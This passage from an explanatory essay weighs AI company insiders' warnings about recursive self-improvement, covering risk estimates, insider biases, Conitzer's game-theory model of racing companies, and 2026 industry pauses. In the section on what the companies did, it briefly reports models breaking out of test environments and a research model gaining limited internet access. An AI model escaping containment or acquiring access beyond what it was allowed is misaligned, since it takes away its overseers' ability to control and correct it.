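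Others inside the companies besides Zuckerberg also had doubts. The company researcher who expected gradual change told Field that people were wrong to imagine self-improvement suddenly starting to work one day. Conitzer quotes a 2026 post for Anthropic by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who argue that recursive self-improvement would not immediately change industry or society, because more intelligence cannot shorten a drug trial that takes decades. Their argument is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology, although Favaro and Clark still encourage work on ways to slow down or pause.

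Some researchers have become less worried about alignment itself. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* argues against this optimism, but describes researchers who now think most of the problem is solved and cites an estimate that fell from 40–50% to 5–8%. One reason for the optimism is that language models understand human values much better than many researchers expected in 2019, though a model can understand those values without sharing them.

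### How much weight insiders deserve

The best reason to trust company researchers is that they see new models before anyone else and know how well the training methods work. Outsiders can check only part of what they say. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, which supports the claim that progress has sped up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public cannot judge it independently.

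Hubinger and Pachocki know more than almost anyone about how capable the next models will be and how well people can align them. But an estimate of extinction risk also depends on how governments would react and whether an AI system could kill people in every part of the world, and their inside knowledge gives them no comparable advantage on those questions.

These warnings, like the responses of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, may be skewed by selection. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join a company trying to build it, and Field's interviewees mentioned "deep believers" who had left universities for the companies. The replies to Coxon were also self-selected, since staff who disagreed with him had less reason to say so in public.

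Agreement among insiders is weaker evidence because they share a culture. Field's interviewees generally said that their colleagues thought as they did. People who discuss the same scenarios every day may pass on mistakes as well as insights, so a hundred opinions from one company are much weaker evidence than a hundred formed independently. Culture also affects what university researchers say, but in the opposite direction. If colleagues mock anyone who mentions an intelligence explosion, a lack of public concern at universities may partly reflect researchers' caution about their reputations.

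Commercial interest affects some claims more than others. A company about to sell shares gains if investors believe its models will soon do the work of thousands of researchers. Anthropic went public ten weeks after Hubinger's post, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It is harder to see what Anthropic gains when its head of alignment science says the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence. Such warnings could still help a leading company if they led to rules that held back its competitors.

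Coxon's case is the hardest to explain by self-interest. He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), giving up shares shortly before investors could buy them on the stock market. Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. He may well have meant it, but he didn't have to give up anything to say so. Christiano had no equity in OpenAI, though readers of his statement questioned how freely a board member could criticise the company.

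### An academic at a safety meeting

In October 2026 Conitzer attended a meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, where recursive self-improvement was arguably the main topic. His account, published that November, is useful because he is an academic who found talk of an intelligence explosion faintly absurd in 2017. He still thinks academics are more cautious than others about predicting the future, but he now finds it very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI will not manage soon. Some colleagues expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon, yet seem to live as they did before.

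As an ordinary user, Conitzer also asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so without further help, then made some improvements when he asked. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that built it, so this small experiment shows that AI can carry out the routine steps of training a model, but doesn't show that it can invent a better successor.

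At the meeting, Conitzer joined a working group that was supposed to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement. One person refused to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing computer security weaknesses to making sure AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

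Conitzer thinks they differed so much because they were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI that mostly stayed inside computers. Others imagined AI that ran factories and robots but still thought in ways people could follow. Still others imagined AI whose thinking people could no more follow than a dog could follow a choice between two foreign countries. He doubts that anyone has worked out which of these to expect, and he would go ahead only if people first learned to think clearly about the question. His position is more modest than Hubinger's and doesn't require an estimate of the risk.

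Conitzer also uses game theory to examine why companies might go ahead with something they fear. Suppose two companies each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A company that starts gains 1, but each project causes expected damage of *r* to both companies. Starting a project therefore changes a company's result by 1 − *r*, whatever its rival does. Each company ends up with 1 − 2*r* if both start and 0 if neither does.

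When *r* is between ½ and 1, the companies face a Prisoner's Dilemma: each does better by starting, but both would be better off if neither did. With *r* = ¾, for example, each ends up with −½. If *r* is above 1, even a selfish company should refrain.

The result changes if the danger is the same whether one company starts or both do, as it would be if any such project would end humanity or none would. With *r* = 1.5, a company whose rival has started gets −0.5 if it also starts and −1.5 if it holds back, so it starts. If the rival holds back, the company gets −0.5 if it starts and 0 if it holds back, so it holds back. Each company's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. Conitzer compares the companies to neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable, who both keep lighting candles because each expects the other to.

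This model is deliberately simple, and real companies don't face a single decision or agree about the size of *r*. But it shows how Pachocki could sincerely fear recursive self-improvement and still direct OpenAI's research towards it. It also shows why the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted ways to verify a slowdown, since a company that trusted its rival to stop would have much less reason to continue.

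### What the companies did

On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Amodei had called for a slowdown in an essay. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some evaluations that summer after their models broke out of test environments, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

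Three larger pauses are known from Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026), OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

| Date | Company | What it paused | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
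| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. Most companies would stop to investigate such an incident, whatever they thought about extinction, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The pause shows that OpenAI took the security problem seriously, but it is weak evidence about how the company viewed larger risks such as extinction.

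Anthropic's delay is more revealing because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that its purpose was to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but its smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

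Another of Anthropic's measures relates more closely to what Field's interviewees feared. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. That delay is short compared with the many months it takes to build a new model, but it would matter much more if AI cut that time to a few weeks.

All of this is weak evidence of what most company researchers believe. Executives decide on pauses, and they have to consider governments, customers and investors as well as their staff's fears. A six-week delay would make sense to someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% but might seem far too short to someone who put it at 20%. Continuing to build AI also doesn't show that the warnings are insincere. In Conitzer's second game, even a company that expects the project to do more harm than good will carry on if it thinks its rival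 will.
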